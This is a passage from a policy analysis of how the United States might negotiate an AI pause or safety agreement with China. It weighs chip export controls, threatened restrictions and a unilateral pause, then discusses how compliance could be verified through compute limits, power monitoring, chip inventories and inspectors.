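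But the controls may also make second place less attractive. If Chinese leaders expected an overwhelmingly strong United States to dictate terms to them, they might value second place at 0.2 instead of 0.5. They would then sign only if they thought the risk was above 29 percent, and the controls would have achieved almost nothing.

Salib's approach makes the deal better for China and refusing it worse. If a deal that did not fix China in second place were worth 0.7, and *q* were again 50 percent, China would do better by signing at any risk above 7 percent. If the threatened restrictions would also lower its payoff from refusing by 0.1, it should sign even if it saw no danger in AI.

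The AI Futures Project would try to change China's estimate of the risk. A government that halts its most valuable industry gives better evidence of its fears than one that publishes warnings while its companies keep developing AI. But *q* rises during the pause, because Chinese developers can catch up while negotiations continue.

| Position | First American move | What China gets by agreeing | What China gets by waiting |
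|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighten controls and extend the lead | Less danger, from second place | Time to evade the controls or make its own chips |
| Salib | Threaten restrictions | Less danger, no restrictions and no fixed second place | Little, if it believes the threat |
| Lifland | Pause AI research | Less danger, from a rival that has already stopped | A smaller American lead |

The last column shows the main weakness of pausing first: China gains by prolonging the talks. The negotiations that led to the 1972 missile agreement took about two and a half years, far longer than any current estimate of the American lead. Lifland's fallback of resuming development if the talks failed would discourage stalling, but American negotiators would have to recognize it while the United States still had a lead.

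Salib's approach gives China the best reason to agree, but it requires more of the United States. Amodei has argued that even a stable balance between equally strong powers would be unsafe, so he would probably see a deal that let China catch up as a defeat. The threat also has to be believable. Washington already restricts the best chips, which leaves it less to threaten with, and China can retaliate, as it showed in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earth minerals.

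The three positions overlap more than the table suggests. Tighter controls could serve as the threat Salib describes if Washington said what China could do to have them lifted. The AI Futures Project also wants to slow China down if talks fail. But unlike the other two, Anthropic has not said what China would get in return for restraint, apart from a safer world in which the United States is ahead.

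### Whether Anthropic would trade the controls

A negotiator can use a restriction as leverage by threatening to tighten it if the other side refuses, or by promising to relax it if the other side agrees. Amodei seems to rule out the promise. In January 2026, he called selling advanced chips to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Someone who believes that would not offer the chips in exchange for an agreement.

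Controls that stay in place whatever China does can still slow it down, and they may make a deal more attractive to China by reducing its hopes of winning. But China has no reason to make concessions to get the controls lifted if it expects them to stay either way, so Anthropic cannot call them permanent and also count on them as a bargaining chip.

Anthropic's lobbying in Congress could make it harder for a president to offer China chips in exchange for a safety agreement. Mowshowitz reports that the three chip bills Amodei backed in November include AI Overwatch, which would give lawmakers a veto over sales to China. If it became law, Congress could block sales the president had promised, and Chinese negotiators would know this in advance.

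The US government decides whether to relax the chip controls, and it has already relaxed them for money. President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. The government might therefore also relax them in exchange for a verified limit on Chinese AI, which would be a better deal from Anthropic's point of view.

Anthropic could also offer something other than chips. In 2024 Amodei wanted to give adversaries a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing, and in early 2025 he was willing to let Chinese drug developers rent time on American models. Such access is easier to withdraw than an exported chip. But Anthropic has since barred Chinese-owned companies from Claude, and the November summary of the third step mentions no such offer.

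A verified pause would weaken part of the case for the chip controls. If inspectors could confirm that Chinese labs were not training more powerful models, the labs could not use extra chips to overtake the United States. The Chinese state could still use the chips for surveillance or to run military systems, so Amodei would have reason to keep some restrictions. He could answer Xiang directly by saying which ones he would give up if verification worked. Anthropic would lose nothing by saying so unless China agreed.

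### What a verifiable agreement would require

The parties to an agreement have to decide what it limits before anyone can check compliance. In Leicht and Singer, Anton Leicht lists several things an agreement could limit in the American industry: what models can do, how developers allocate their computing power, or how they divide resources between running current models and developing new ones. The parties then have to choose who checks. Leicht considers embedded evaluators the most obvious choice, with government agencies or rival companies as alternatives.

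Some limits are easier to verify than others. Lifland favors capping the compute that companies spend on AI research, whereas Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. American and Chinese inspectors could disagree for a long time about whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They would have less room to disagree about the number of chips, though they would still have to find out whether those chips were being used for research or to serve customers.

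Large training runs are difficult to hide. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, a run on 100,000 chips draws 150 to 200 megawatts, about as much as a small city uses. Satellite images and power records would probably reveal the run.

That advantage would fade during a long pause. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model to a quarter each year, as Amodei has guessed, the same run would need 25,000 chips after one year and about 1,600 after three. Those 1,600 chips would draw about 3 megawatts, which the power supply of a single industrial building could provide. An agreement would have to lower its limit every year or restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to see than a data center. Progress would slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but the falling need for compute is still a good reason to doubt, as Amodei does, that a pause would last.

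Smuggling makes the count harder still. If the estimates are right, hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China this way. To give inspectors an honest inventory, China would have to reveal chips it was never supposed to have and the routes they took. It would be more likely to do this if the United States promised not to use the information to close those routes or punish the buyers. But China will trust that promise less as Washington works harder to enforce the controls.

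Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment, but giving them employee-like access would be a problem between countries. China would presumably demand the same access to Anthropic that Americans got to DeepSeek. Anthropic would then have to let inspectors Beijing trusts examine the methods it accuses Chinese companies of stealing. Inspectors from neutral countries might reduce the problem, as might equipment that reports how much computing a data center does without revealing what the computing is for.

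A "truly global" pause would also have to cover more than two countries. Several Chinese companies have published the weights of powerful models, so a developer in a third country with enough chips could continue training one after the United States and China had both stopped. The two governments could deal with this by limiting who gets large numbers of chips, so a global pause might need export controls too, with China helping to enforce them.

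Nobody yet knows how well any of this would work. Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says it is unclear what is technically possible. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development. American and Chinese researchers could work on such tools now, before their governments agree on a limit, and Anthropic could support that work without dropping its support for any chip control.
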